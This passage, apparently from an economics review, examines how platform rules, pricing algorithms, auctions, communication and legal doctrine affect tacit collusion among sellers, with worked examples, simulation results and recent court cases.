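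2. The holder stays on display, alone, as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount, A.
3. If the holder raises its price, or a rival undercuts it by more than A, the cheapest seller takes over both the display and the advantage.

Suppose four sellers have no costs, and buyers together want one unit per period and will pay up to 10 for it. The sellers can jointly earn at most 10 per period, or 2.5 each. The platform sets A at 2.5.

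A seller that charges 9.99 in the first period takes the whole market and earns almost 10. From then on it charges 2.5. Its rivals would have to charge less than zero to undercut it by more than 2.5, so it keeps the display and earns 2.5 per period forever. It would have earned the same 2.5 per period by colluding, so it gains almost 7.5 in the first period and loses nothing later. In the formula for the critical discount factor, (πD − πC)/(πD − πP) becomes (10 − 2.5)/(10 − 2.5) = 1, which no seller's δ can reach.

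The colluders also have trouble sharing the market. If all four keep charging 10, the platform keeps showing the same seller. To give the others a turn, that seller must raise its price and give up its protection, and each handover is another chance for somebody to cheat.

A smaller advantage gives a weaker guarantee. If π(p) is the one-period profit of the only seller on display at price p, and pᵐ is the price that maximises it, the rule forces prices down to cost whenever δ is below

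(1 − 1/n) × π(pᵐ)/(π(pᵐ) − π(A)).

In the example this is 7.5/(10 − A).

| Advantage A | Collusion is impossible if δ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (the simple rule) | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 | 1 |

### Why it works at any discount factor

The example considers only sellers who all charge 10 from the start. To rule out every other scheme, including those in which prices start low and rise later, Johnson and colleagues assume that the advantage A satisfies π(A) ≥ π(pᵐ)/n and A ≤ pᵐ. Their proof covers every subgame perfect equilibrium in which sellers do not randomise.

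1. Suppose that in some equilibrium buyers pay more than cost. Let P be the highest price they ever pay, and look at the first period in which they pay it. Either this is the opening period or the price has just risen. The price can rise only if the holder raises its own price and so gives up its protection. In both cases, the cheapest seller wins the display.
2. Any of the n sellers could therefore charge slightly less than P in that period, win the display and earn almost π(P).
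3. From the next period on, that seller could charge A, or keep its current price if that is lower. It would not have raised its price, and no rival could undercut it by more than A without charging less than zero. It would keep the display for ever.
4. Together the sellers earn at most π(P) per period, so at least one of them can expect no more than an average of π(P)/n per period by following the scheme. By deviating, this seller earns almost π(P) at once and at least about π(P)/n in every later period. It gains at any δ below 1.

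The scheme is therefore not an equilibrium. If P is above pᵐ, the deviator charges pᵐ instead and the argument still works. If prices approach P without reaching it, the argument applies to the first period in which they come close enough. Only a price equal to cost can be sustained, and charging it in every period is an equilibrium.

The proof is consistent with the folk theorem because rivals can no longer hold the advantaged seller to zero profit by pricing at cost, since buyers do not see the rivals' low prices.

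Buyers still lose variety, since they see a single product. Compared with full collusion among patient sellers, they gain on balance if

n < exp(1 + exp((a − c − a₀)/μ)).

Two sellers always meet this condition. In the market with a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 1/4, practically any number of sellers does. But if four or more sellers are already competing, showing only one of them makes buyers worse off. The platform therefore needs some idea of whether its sellers are colluding before it adopts the rule.

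Showing several sellers under the dynamic rule would preserve more variety, but it would also let the other displayed sellers retaliate against one that cuts its price. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”*, prove that prices still fall to cost if A is large and k(k − 1)exp(a/μ) < n − k, where k is the number of sellers shown and n is the number in the market. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. With a = 2 and μ = 1/4, showing two sellers would satisfy it only if the market had almost 6,000 sellers.

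### Simulated sellers that learn by trial and error

The proof assumes that sellers work out all the consequences of the rule. Many sellers on real platforms leave pricing to software, so Johnson and colleagues also tested both rules on programs that use Q-learning. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation.

Each program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, x) for every situation s and price x. Here the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging x now and the best available prices afterwards. When the program charges x, earns a profit π and finds itself in a new situation s′, it updates one entry:

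new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + δ × (highest entry for s′)].

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old entry is 5. The program earns 0.4, and the highest entry for the new situation is 6. The new entry is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.4 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.17.

Usually the program charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it experiments with a random one. In the main simulations, the chance of experimenting started at 100% and fell to 37% after 100,000 periods and to below 1% after 500,000. A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will find the best strategy under fairly weak conditions. This isn't guaranteed when two programs learn at once, because each keeps changing the other's environment, but behavior stabilized in nearly all the runs.

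The details and figures below come from Johnson and colleagues (2020). Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 and a δ of 0.95, chose among 15 prices from 1 to 2.1. Each simulation ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. The platform applied its rule to a share γ of buyers and showed the rest both products. For the dynamic rule it set A at 0.3, which in theory is large enough to force prices down to cost when μ = 1/4 and every buyer sees only one seller, since no program could charge less than 1. With μ = 1/20, A would have to be slightly above 0.4.

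| | Varied tastes (μ = 1/4) | Close substitutes (μ = 1/20) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium price, no rule | 1.473 | 1.100 |
| Fully collusive price, no rule | 1.925 | 1.893 |
| Programs' price, no rule | 1.682 | 1.737 |
| Simple rule for all buyers: price | −7% | −8% |
| Simple rule for all buyers: consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule at the best γ: price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic rule at the best γ: consumer surplus | +25% | +75% |

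Without a rule, the programs set prices 46% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to full collusion when buyers' tastes varied, and 80% of the way when the products were close substitutes. The simple rule harmed buyers in the first market, as the theory of a patient cartel predicts, but helped them in the second. The dynamic rule helped buyers in both markets.

The results were similar for many other learning settings. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with varied tastes and γ at 0.7, the simple rule raised consumer surplus in 13% of cases and the dynamic rule in 68%. With three sellers, the figures were 0% and 98%. In the published article, Johnson and colleagues again find that the gains may require a rule based on past behaviour. They explain that such rules stop the programs from taking turns and splitting the industry's profits.

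The simulations only partly support the theorem. With varied tastes, theory predicts a price of 1.00, but the simulated price falls 18%, to about 1.38. With close substitutes, it stays near 1.48, well above the 1.10 that competing sellers would charge with no rule.

The dynamic rule also lost much of its effect when it covered every buyer, the case the theorem describes. A seller without the advantage then sells nothing over a wide range of prices, so its program cannot learn which of those prices is better. Making the advantage larger also eventually reduced the benefit to buyers, although in theory it should have made no difference. Programs did better when they could track which seller held the advantage, and consumer surplus then rose by as much as 50% when buyers' tastes varied. This suggests that a platform should tell sellers how its rule works.

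The most important test of this view is whether the rules work on very patient traders, and those results are discouraging. With varied tastes, the dynamic rule could raise consumer surplus at every discount factor tried except the highest, 0.99. The theorem does not explain this exception. It may occur because learning is difficult when distant profits matter so much, but software that changes prices many times a day would have a discount factor even closer to 1.

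### Hiding sellers above a price threshold

A platform can also display every seller whose price is at or below some threshold. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) study such rules in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*. These rules need not reduce variety.

If sellers have a cost of 6 and the threshold is 6.10, a seller that charges more than 6.10 sells nothing. If they would charge more than this in an ordinary one-shot equilibrium, each now charges exactly 6.10, and buyers see all of them at almost the lowest possible price. Brero and colleagues prove that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium when the sellers play a known, finite number of rounds. Their uniqueness result does not cover endless play, but even then nobody can buy at more than 6.10, however patient the sellers are.

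The rule is in effect a price cap, so it has the usual weakness that the operator must know the sellers' costs. If the cost rises to 6.50, no seller can cover it under the cap, and trade stops.

Brero and colleagues had the platform learn too, so that it could find rules that work better. Its program tried a rule, let two Q-learning sellers adapt to it for 50,000 periods, and then scored the rule by the resulting consumer surplus. The thresholds it found brought consumer surplus close to the maximum, and the platform displayed both sellers, each charging the lowest profitable price available to them. These thresholds did better than either form of price-directed prominence.

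When the sellers' cost rose from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, a single fixed threshold left buyers with no surplus. A threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices did much better, provided the platform's program had also trained on random prices. But high prices can result from high costs or from collusion, and a rule that tolerates them in one case may tolerate them in the other. Sellers more calculating than these programs might learn to price as if their costs had risen.

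These simulations allowed only five prices, to save computing time. With five prices, the simple form of price-directed prominence helped buyers in the market with varied tastes, but it harmed them when Johnson and colleagues allowed 15. Evidently, details of the simulation can change the size and even the direction of such effects.

### An auction that exploits tacit collusion

An operator may even be able to profit from the traders' patience. In *Mechanism Design with Tacit Collusion*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung (2002) consider an auctioneer who sells one item per period to the same bidders. Each bidder's value for the item is a new random draw every period. The auctioneer chooses the rules once, before the first period. Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung assume that the bidders, who cannot talk to each other, settle on the equilibrium that is best for them as a group.

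The auction works like this:

1. Each bidder learns its value and decides whether to pay a fixed fee.
2. If everyone pays, they submit sealed bids and the highest bidder gets the item. Each bidder pays its own bid and receives the average of the others' bids. These payments cancel out, so the auctioneer keeps only the fees.
3. If anyone refuses to pay the fee, the auctioneer keeps the fees of the others and sells nothing in that period.

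Let w* be a bidder's average gain from the sealed-bid stage, and w₀ the average gain of a bidder with the lowest possible value. The fee is (1 − δ)w₀ + δw*. The bidders can sustain payment with a trigger strategy: if anyone refuses, nobody pays again. A bidder with the lowest value is just willing to pay, because by refusing it would lose w₀ now and w* in every later period.

With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, w* is 1/3 and w₀ is 1/6. At a δ of 0.95, the fee is 0.325 per bidder, so the auctioneer collects 0.65 per period. The item is worth 2/3 on average to the bidder who values it more, so the auctioneer captures 97.5% of the possible gains from trade, and this share approaches 100% as δ approaches 1. The best auction for a single round would raise only 5/12, or about 0.42.

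The bidders might prefer to pay the fee only when they value the item highly, but they cannot tell whether the others will pay, and they get nothing for the fee unless everyone pays. Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung prove that the bidders' best plan as a group is to pay every time. Bidders who could talk first might compare their values and skip the periods in which none of them wanted the item much, so the auctioneer can exploit tacit collusion but not collusion with communication.

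The result depends heavily on the seller's commitment to the rules. If she could choose a new auction in each period, patient bidders could boycott every auction that charged them anything, and she would earn nothing in the equilibrium they like best. To set the fee, she must also know the bidders' discount factor and the distribution of their values. Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung offer a version for three or more bidders that survives renegotiation, but they concede that such an auction works badly when bidders come and go unexpectedly.

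### Cost changes and more efficient entrants

Entry is also a problem for price-directed prominence. The simplest dynamic rule would give all future sales to whoever was cheapest in the first period, as long as that seller never raised its price. In theory this forces prices down to cost at any δ below 1, but it shuts out every later entrant. It could also leave buyers with a high price permanently if the programs had not learned to compete by the first period. Johnson and colleagues therefore let a rival take over by undercutting the current holder by more than A.

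This safeguard is weaker than it looks if sellers can charge any price down to zero but no lower. For the rule to work at every discount factor, π(A) must be positive, so A must exceed the cost. Suppose two sellers have a cost of 6 and buyers will pay up to 10. The sellers can earn at most 4 per period together, so A must allow a profit of 2, which makes it 8. No one can then replace a holder that charges 6, because even an entrant with a cost of 3 would have to charge less than −2.

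If the platform could forbid sellers from charging below cost, an advantage of 2 would be enough to deter the original pair from colluding. The entrant could then charge 3.99 and take over. But the platform would need to know each seller's cost, and price-directed prominence was meant to work without that information.

The platform could also suspend the advantage from time to time and let everyone compete for the display on equal terms. Johnson and colleagues show that prices still fall to cost if suspensions are rare enough. Let τ be the chance that the advantage remains in force in any period. If A is as large as the model allows, the guarantee holds for δ below (n − 1)/(n − τ). This limit is below 1 for any fixed τ below 1, so the guarantee does not cover every δ below 1.

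If four sellers set prices daily and face a yearly interest rate of 5%, the platform could suspend the advantage only about once every seven years on average and still keep the guarantee. If the sellers' effective δ were 0.9, it could do so almost every third day. The more patient the sellers are, the longer an efficient entrant may have to wait.

Another concern is that sellers who compete for the display on price alone may lower quality to cut their prices. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and present their rules as a proof of concept, not as the best rules for a real platform.

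### Whether the operator gains

A private platform will adopt these rules only if they serve its interests, which depends largely on how it charges sellers. In the example with four sellers and no costs, a platform that takes 15% of revenue earns 1.5 per period when the sellers collude at 10. Under the dynamic rule, the price and the commission both fall to zero.

A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale has more reason to want low prices, which can increase the number of sales. Johnson and colleagues show that a platform that takes a share of revenue can also gain from the dynamic rule if sellers' costs are high. A cartel may then charge more than the price that maximises revenue, so a price cut increases commissions. This is less likely for products such as software, which cost almost nothing to supply. If a platform that charges per sale would gain from the dynamic rule at its current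 fee, buyers still gain after the platform adjusts the fee in its own interest.

Low prices might also attract more shoppers. In the 2020 simulations with two sellers, varied tastes and γ at 0.7, the dynamic rule reduced revenue per shopper. For total revenue to recover, each 1% gain in consumer surplus would have had to bring in 2% more shoppers, or 0.3% more with close substitutes. The total number of sales would have recovered with increases of only 0.27% and 0.05%, respectively.

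Some platforms have interests that conflict with those of buyers. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers facing an AI shopping agent, a program that chooses products for a buyer. The agent tended to favour products near the top of the list. The platform learned how much weight to give sellers' payments when it ranked products, while the sellers learned how much to pay and how far to manipulate their product descriptions.

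When both the platform and the sellers learned, consumer surplus fell by 37.1%. It fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, but rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality. This is not tacit collusion in the usual sense, because a formula fixed the prices and the sellers' profits fell. The simulated platform earned money only from sellers' payments for position, so it had no incentive to protect buyers. The result illustrates what an operator with such incentives may do, but not how common those incentives are.

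Platforms may also use rules based on past behaviour to raise prices on other sites. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) models a platform that promotes products that have sold well on its own site. A seller then has a reason to charge more on other sites, because this moves sales to the platform and improves the seller's future ranking there. The platform can get much the same effect as it would from a contract that forbids sellers to charge less elsewhere.

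## The view that reaching an understanding is the main obstacle

The folk theorems describe firms that already know the collusive price, their own shares and the punishment for cheating. On the third view, rivals who cannot talk rarely reach this shared understanding. Competing in every round remains an equilibrium, so patience alone gives a firm no reason to expect its rivals to collude.

Illegal cartels are evidence for this view. Their members risk heavy fines, and in some countries prison, to meet and agree on prices. They would have little reason to take that risk if they could reach the same prices just by watching each other.

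### What the firms have to settle

A game has many equilibria, and the players have to end up in the same one. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Colluding firms must settle on at least a price, a division of the market and a punishment.

Firms trying to collude may not want the same price. Suppose buyers want 20 − p units at a price of p, and two firms with unit costs of 6 and 8 split sales equally. The first firm's profit is highest at a price of 13 and the second's at 14. The first firm may also object to an equal split, since its costs are lower.

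Firms find it even harder to reach an understanding about punishments. In the quantity game, two firms can deter cheating if each would respond to it by producing 1/3 forever, or by producing 5/12 for one period and then returning to 1/4. If one firm expects the short punishment and the other the permanent one, the first returns to 1/4 after one period while its rival keeps producing 1/3, which the first may mistake for new cheating.

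Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who cannot talk often coordinate on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. A round number, last year's price or an equal split can each be a focal point. Focal points are most useful for coordinating on prices, which rivals can see and copy, and less useful for punishments, because nobody observes a punishment until somebody has cheated.

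### How much confidence a firm needs

Even with only one collusive plan to consider, each firm must decide whether to trust the other to follow it. Suppose that in the quantity game each firm can produce only the collusive output, 1/4, or the one-shot equilibrium output, 1/3. A firm's profits, multiplied by 144 to give whole numbers, are as follows.

| | Rival produces 1/4 | Rival produces 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
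| Firm produces 1/4 | 18 | 15 |
| Firm produces 1/3 | 20 | 16 |

The critical discount factor for the trigger strategy is (20 − 18)/(20 − 16) = 0.5. But a firm with a discount factor of exactly 0.5 gains nothing from the strategy even if its rival follows it, and loses 1 if its rival competes, so it would have to be certain that its rival would follow the strategy before trying it.

At a δ of 0.75, following the trigger strategy is worth 4 more than always producing 1/3 if the rival follows it too, and 1 less if the rival always competes. The firm should therefore try the strategy if it thinks its rival has at least a 1/5 chance of following it. In general, the chance must be at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

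The critical discount factor does not depend on how much a firm loses when it alone holds back output, because the firm's profit in that case, 15, does not appear in the formula. But that loss does affect whether collusion gets started. Suppose a market rule cuts this profit from 15 to 6, for example by sending most buyers to the cheaper seller, and leaves the other profits unchanged.

| δ | Confidence needed, profit of 15 | Confidence needed, profit of 6 |
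|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 5% |

On the third view, this is the main way market rules matter. A rule can make collusion much less likely to begin without making it any less sustainable. But the effect fades as δ approaches 1, because a single period's loss is then very small compared with the value of future collusive profits.

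### Raising the price first

A firm that cannot talk to its rivals can still raise its price and hope that they follow. Harrington and Zhao (2012) model this in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, where two firms each choose between a high and a low price.

Leading a price rise can be expensive. Harrington and Zhao cite research on petrol stations in Quebec, where a station that charged a premium of 2 cents or more per litre for a few hours could lose 35% to 50% of its sales that day. US airlines avoided this cost by announcing future price rises, which they could withdraw before selling any tickets if their rivals did not respond. A ban on announcements that firms can retract would therefore make it harder to start colluding, without changing the profits from colluding or cheating.

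In the model, each firm is either patient, with a δ above the critical discount factor, or myopic, caring only about the current period. A myopic firm always charges the low price. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's, and initially believes the rival is patient with probability α.

A patient firm would like to collude, but would rather let its rival lead and bear the cost. Until one of them leads, it raises its price with probability q each period and otherwise waits. Once a firm has raised its price, its rival knows that the firm is patient. From the next period, each firm follows the trigger strategy if it is patient.

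If neither firm raises its price, each becomes more doubtful about the other. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

α′ = α(1 − q)/(1 − αq).

For example, if α is 0.5 and q is 0.2, one quiet period lowers the belief to 0.44. A manager who sees no price rise cannot tell whether the rival is also waiting or has never considered colluding.

Harrington and Zhao find that the longer firms have gone without colluding, the less likely they are to start in the next period. This probability approaches zero but never reaches it, so patient firms never give up entirely, though two patient firms may still never collude.

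This can happen in the two-output game. At a δ of 0.75, a firm that leads loses 1 at once. If its rival is patient and joins in the next period, the leader earns 2 more than under competition in every period from then on, which is worth 6 today, so it gains a net 5. If its rival is myopic, the leader holds back output for one more period before giving up, and loses 1.75 in total. Leading is therefore better than competing forever only if the probability that the rival is patient exceeds 1.75/6.75, or about 26%.

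As more quiet periods pass, each firm's belief falls towards 26% but never below it. The belief cannot settle above 26%, because a patient firm would then do better by leading immediately than by waiting for a rival that almost never moves.

Each quiet period multiplies the odds that the rival is patient by 1 − q, the chance that a patient firm would have waited. If the odds start at 1 and fall towards 0.35 (a 26% chance that the rival is patient), a patient firm must have a 35% chance of waiting for ever. The probability that two patient firms both wait for ever is then 0.35², or about 12%. When δ is 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.3%, so very patient firms almost always start colluding eventually.

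The model leaves out much of the difficulty of reaching an understanding. It has a single high price and two symmetric firms, and both know in advance how each will respond to a price rise. Harrington and Zhao acknowledge that they do not study how players settle on an equilibrium. Their result concerns doubt about whether a rival is willing to collude. Firms that also disagree about the price would presumably take longer to start colluding.

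### Experiments on patience, numbers and talk

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas in 2018 and found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. But many people do not cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation rates are high only when a player would gain by trying to cooperate despite considerable doubt that the other player will. How confident a player must be that the other will cooperate therefore predicts behaviour better than the critical discount factor alone.

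The number of firms matters for the same reason. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of following a plan, the chance that all of a firm's rivals will follow it is 80% in a market with two firms, 51% with four and 13% with ten. In a 2004 experiment with markets of two to five firms choosing quantities, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found some collusion between two firms. Markets with three firms tended towards the one-shot equilibrium, and firms in markets of four or five never colluded.

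This does not settle which view is right, since adding firms also raises the critical discount factor. Experiments that vary how much sellers can say to each other are more informative. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment by Harrington and others that compared standardised, non-binding announcements with free conversation. The announcements helped sellers collude only in markets with two firms, while free conversation also worked in larger ones. In an older experiment by Holt and Davis, sellers could fill in the blank in a set message about prices. Prices rose at first but eventually returned to the level of markets without announcements.

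### Pricing tools that suggest a plan

Many online sellers use repricing tools, which change prices automatically according to if-then rules that the seller picks on a dashboard. The companies that supply these tools often warn customers about price wars and offer ready-made strategies. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested whether such features help sellers collude.

They recruited participants online in December 2025 and analysed 483 pairs. Two sellers with no costs competed for one unit of demand per period, at whole-number prices from 2 to 10. The cheaper seller won the "buy box" and made the sale, with ties broken at random. The sellers took turns changing their prices over 50 periods, using programs they had to fix in advance. Each program had an opening price, a pricing rule for after winning the buy box, and another for after losing it. Each pair played five such games and could revise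 their programs between games.

In this game, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to charge 2, or for both to charge any other price up to 10. The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct strategies. A seller therefore could not work out from the rules of the game what its rival would do.

All six groups had the same strategies available and differed only in the help they received. The researchers measured the cheaper seller's price, averaged over all periods and games. They also ran the first-game programs against first-game programs from the group without help. "Tit-for-tat" in the table covers programs that broadly keep their price after winning and match the rival's after losing.

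| Help given to both sellers | Average price | Share of tit-for-tat programs | Price against sellers without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 8% | 3.23 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 7% | 3.18 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12% | 3.56 |
| Warning and a chatbot urging high profits | 4.15 | 7% | 3.59 |
| Warning and a menu of three strategies | 4.26 | 23% | 3.53 |
| Warning and one recommended strategy | 5.28 | 40% | 3.86 |

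The last group could click a single button to get a tit-for-tat program with an opening price of 10, along with a message that both sellers would earn more if both used it. Their average price was 1.85 higher than that of sellers with no help. The neutral chatbot made no significant difference, though 74% of participants with access used it. The persuasive chatbot had no significant effect beyond that of the written warning.

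These results fit the third view well. Sellers benefited little from general advice and much more from a specific plan that they knew their rival had been offered. When only one of the two sellers received the recommendation, the price rose by 0.63, about a third as much as when both received it. This comparison uses only first-game programs, but average prices showed no trend from one game to the next, so experience is unlikely to explain the gap.

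The opening price was especially important. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues controlled for the lower of the two opening prices, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Two sellers who match each other's prices stay at the level where they started, so matching can preserve a high price but cannot raise a low one.

Other results fit this view less well. Sellers without any help still charged well above 2, and a single warning about price wars raised the price by 0.70, although it included no plan. Collusion was easier in the experiment than it would be in many real markets, since there were only two sellers and neither could change its program during a game to cheat in the last period. Even so, the average price with the recommended strategy was only 41% of the way from 2 to 10.

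### What US law prohibits

If firms must communicate to collude, a ban on agreements should prevent most collusion. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It is generally lawful for a firm to charge the same high price as a rival if they have not agreed to do so.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, applied this rule to shared pricing software. The court explained that plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must show parallel conduct and "plus factors" that suggest one. These include a motive to conspire, actions against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

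The first two factors are weak evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers. A firm that expects its rivals to match a price cut has good reason not to make one, whether or not the firms have agreed on anything. Trigger strategies work by the same logic, which courts call interdependence.

Guests of several casino hotels in Atlantic City had sued the hotels and Cendyn, the company behind pricing software called Rainmaker. They alleged that:

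- each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private data on prices and occupancy, and the software used the data of all the hotels to recommend prices to each of them;
- the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, and needed special permission to override them;
- between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%;
- a Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

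A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026. It said casino hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble. The hotels' failure to cut prices as occupancy fell therefore supported an inference of collusion, and the judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

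Repeated-game theory does offer another explanation. Patient hotels could hold back for fear of a price war, even though gambling revenue makes undercutting more tempting and so raises the critical discount factor. The allegations about private data are stronger evidence, because a hotel competing independently has little reason to let its rivals benefit from data on its current prices and occupancy.

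At this stage the judges had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the hotels colluded or how Rainmaker works. The plaintiffs will have to prove those allegations later. The judges also accepted that firms should not be liable merely because a whole industry uses the same software.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's advisory, describes the Third Circuit's ruling on Atlantic City hotels as the first time a federal appeals court has allowed claims of algorithmic price-fixing to survive a motion to dismiss. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a similar case about hotels in Las Vegas. The courts ruled differently partly because the plaintiffs alleged different facts. According to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels*, the Las Vegas plaintiffs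 did not dispute on appeal that the software did not pool the hotels' data, and the Ninth Circuit held that using the same software was not enough to infer an agreement.

US law is thus unclear about tools like the one in the experiment. A repricing company could offer rival sellers the same one-click strategy without collecting their private data. A court might find an agreement where sellers knowingly accepted a plan that works only if their rivals accept it too. It would be much harder to hold sellers liable under Section 1 if each had picked the default for their own reasons.

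### What EU law prohibits

The European Union also bans agreements to fix prices, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies even without an agreement. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. In guidelines adopted in September 2026, the European Commission (2026) states that this "collective dominance" can arise from tacit coordination alone.

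The Commission lists four factors for establishing it, and the first is whether the firms can reach terms of coordination. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, summarises the others as the firms' ability to monitor each other, a credible deterrent, and rivals and customers too weak to disrupt the arrangement.

The European Commission concedes that authorities have rarely used Article 102 in this way. It adds that wider use of algorithms may lead to more such findings, because algorithms can make coordination possible in more complex markets.

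The provision is still a limited remedy for high prices. The authority must show an abuse as well as prove that firms are jointly dominant. The 2026 guidelines deal with exclusionary abuses, such as conduct that shuts out competitors. They would not obviously cover firms that kept prices high but did not try to keep out potential entrants.

### Whether rivals can manage without talking

Supporters of the folk-theorem view can reply that firms do not need a full plan to begin. One firm can raise its price a little, see whether the others match it, and try again. At each step, the firm risks only a small loss and learns something about its rivals. Firms can also communicate through any choice the market allows them, as bidders in the US spectrum auctions did with the last digits of their bids.

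Fast price changes strengthen this reply. A seller that changes its price every few minutes can raise it and reverse the increase before losing many sales. Faster changes also raise δ, and in the two-output game the chance of never colluding falls from 12% to 0.3% as δ rises from 0.75 to 0.95. But speed does not help firms agree on how to share a market, and the experiments still suggest that four or more firms have difficulty reaching an understanding when they cannot talk.

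Pricing programs are a more serious challenge to this view, because they may reach high prices without anyone intending it. Johnson and colleagues simulated Q-learning programs that kept prices well above the one-shot equilibrium, although the programs were not instructed to collude and could communicate only through their prices. Language models that designed their own pricing rules also reached high prices in some versions of the setting Hillenbrand and colleagues studied. A law against agreements is hard to apply if the programs' owners never had an understanding.

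Those who favour changing the rules of the market would argue that the dynamic form of price-directed prominence removes the collusive equilibria themselves, so in theory it does not matter whether sellers reach an understanding by talking, by imitating each other or by trial and error. Rules that only make an understanding harder to reach give no such guarantee, but a platform can remove a default strategy or ban retractable price announcements without knowing the sellers' costs or hiding any products from buyers.

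## Does hiding rivals' prices and sales weaken collusion?

Firms that have settled on a high price need to notice when one of them undercuts it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made this the central problem of collusion. Rivals are likely to respond immediately to an open price cut, so a seller would rather offer discounts in private. If its rivals detect them slowly or not at all, the firms can't hold the price far above the competitive level.

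Discounts to many small customers are hard to hide. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 discounts and a 99.996% chance of hearing about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected secret discounts to go mainly to large buyers.

When sellers can't see each other's prices and sales, they have to infer cheating from the customers they lose, but they also lose customers by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a gambler deciding, after a run of losses, whether the die is unfair. In one of Stigler's calculations, five sellers serve 20 buyers, and each buyer has a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller. A price-cutter can take extra business worth 14.6% of its average sales from each rival before that rival becomes suspicious. With 400 buyers the figure is only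 2.6%, because random changes in sales are proportionally smaller when there are more buyers.

Governments make it easier for suppliers to collude by opening sealed bids in public. Stigler called this practice "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". His argument suggests that a market operator can weaken collusion by hiding each firm's prices and sales.

### Price wars without cheating

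Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what colluding firms can do when they see only a noisy market price. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Each firm holds its output down to an agreed level.
2. At the end of the period, all firms see the market price. It depends on their total output and on random changes in demand, and no firm sees what the others produced.
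3. If the price is below a set level, the trigger price, every firm produces its one-shot equilibrium output for a fixed number of periods.
4. The firms then go back to the lower output, whatever happened to the price during the war.

In equilibrium no firm cheats, and all of them know it. When the price falls below the trigger, they know weak demand caused it, but they start a price war anyway because cheating would become profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

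The quantity game shows how much the firms lose from this. Suppose again that two firms can each produce only 1/4 or 1/3. With profits multiplied by 144, a firm earns 2 more per period when both collude than when both compete, and another 2 if it cheats while the other colludes. Let the price be 1 − Q plus a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. (Green and Porter multiply the price by a random factor instead.) The average price is 0.50 if both firms collude and about 0.42 if one cheats.

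Let f be the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the price falls below the trigger although nobody has cheated, and let c be the chance that it does so when one firm has. Let L be the length of the war in discounted periods, δ + δ² + …, with one term for each period. Cheating gains a firm 2 immediately and raises the chance of a war by c − f. A war costs it L times the average gain from colluding, which is 2/(1 + fL) once false alarms are taken into account. Cheating therefore does not pay if

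L(c − 2f) ≥ 1.

For a δ of 0.95, this gives the following results.

| Trigger price | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a war if one firm cheats | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of the collusive gain that firms keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 95% | None is enough | – |
| 0.48 | 34% | 90% | 6 periods | 37% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 75% | 3 periods | 70% |
| 0.42 | 5% | 53% | 3 periods | 87% |
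| 0.40 | 2% | 37% | 4 periods | 93% |
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 9% | 18 periods | 98% |
| 0.30 | 0.003% | 1% | None is enough | – |

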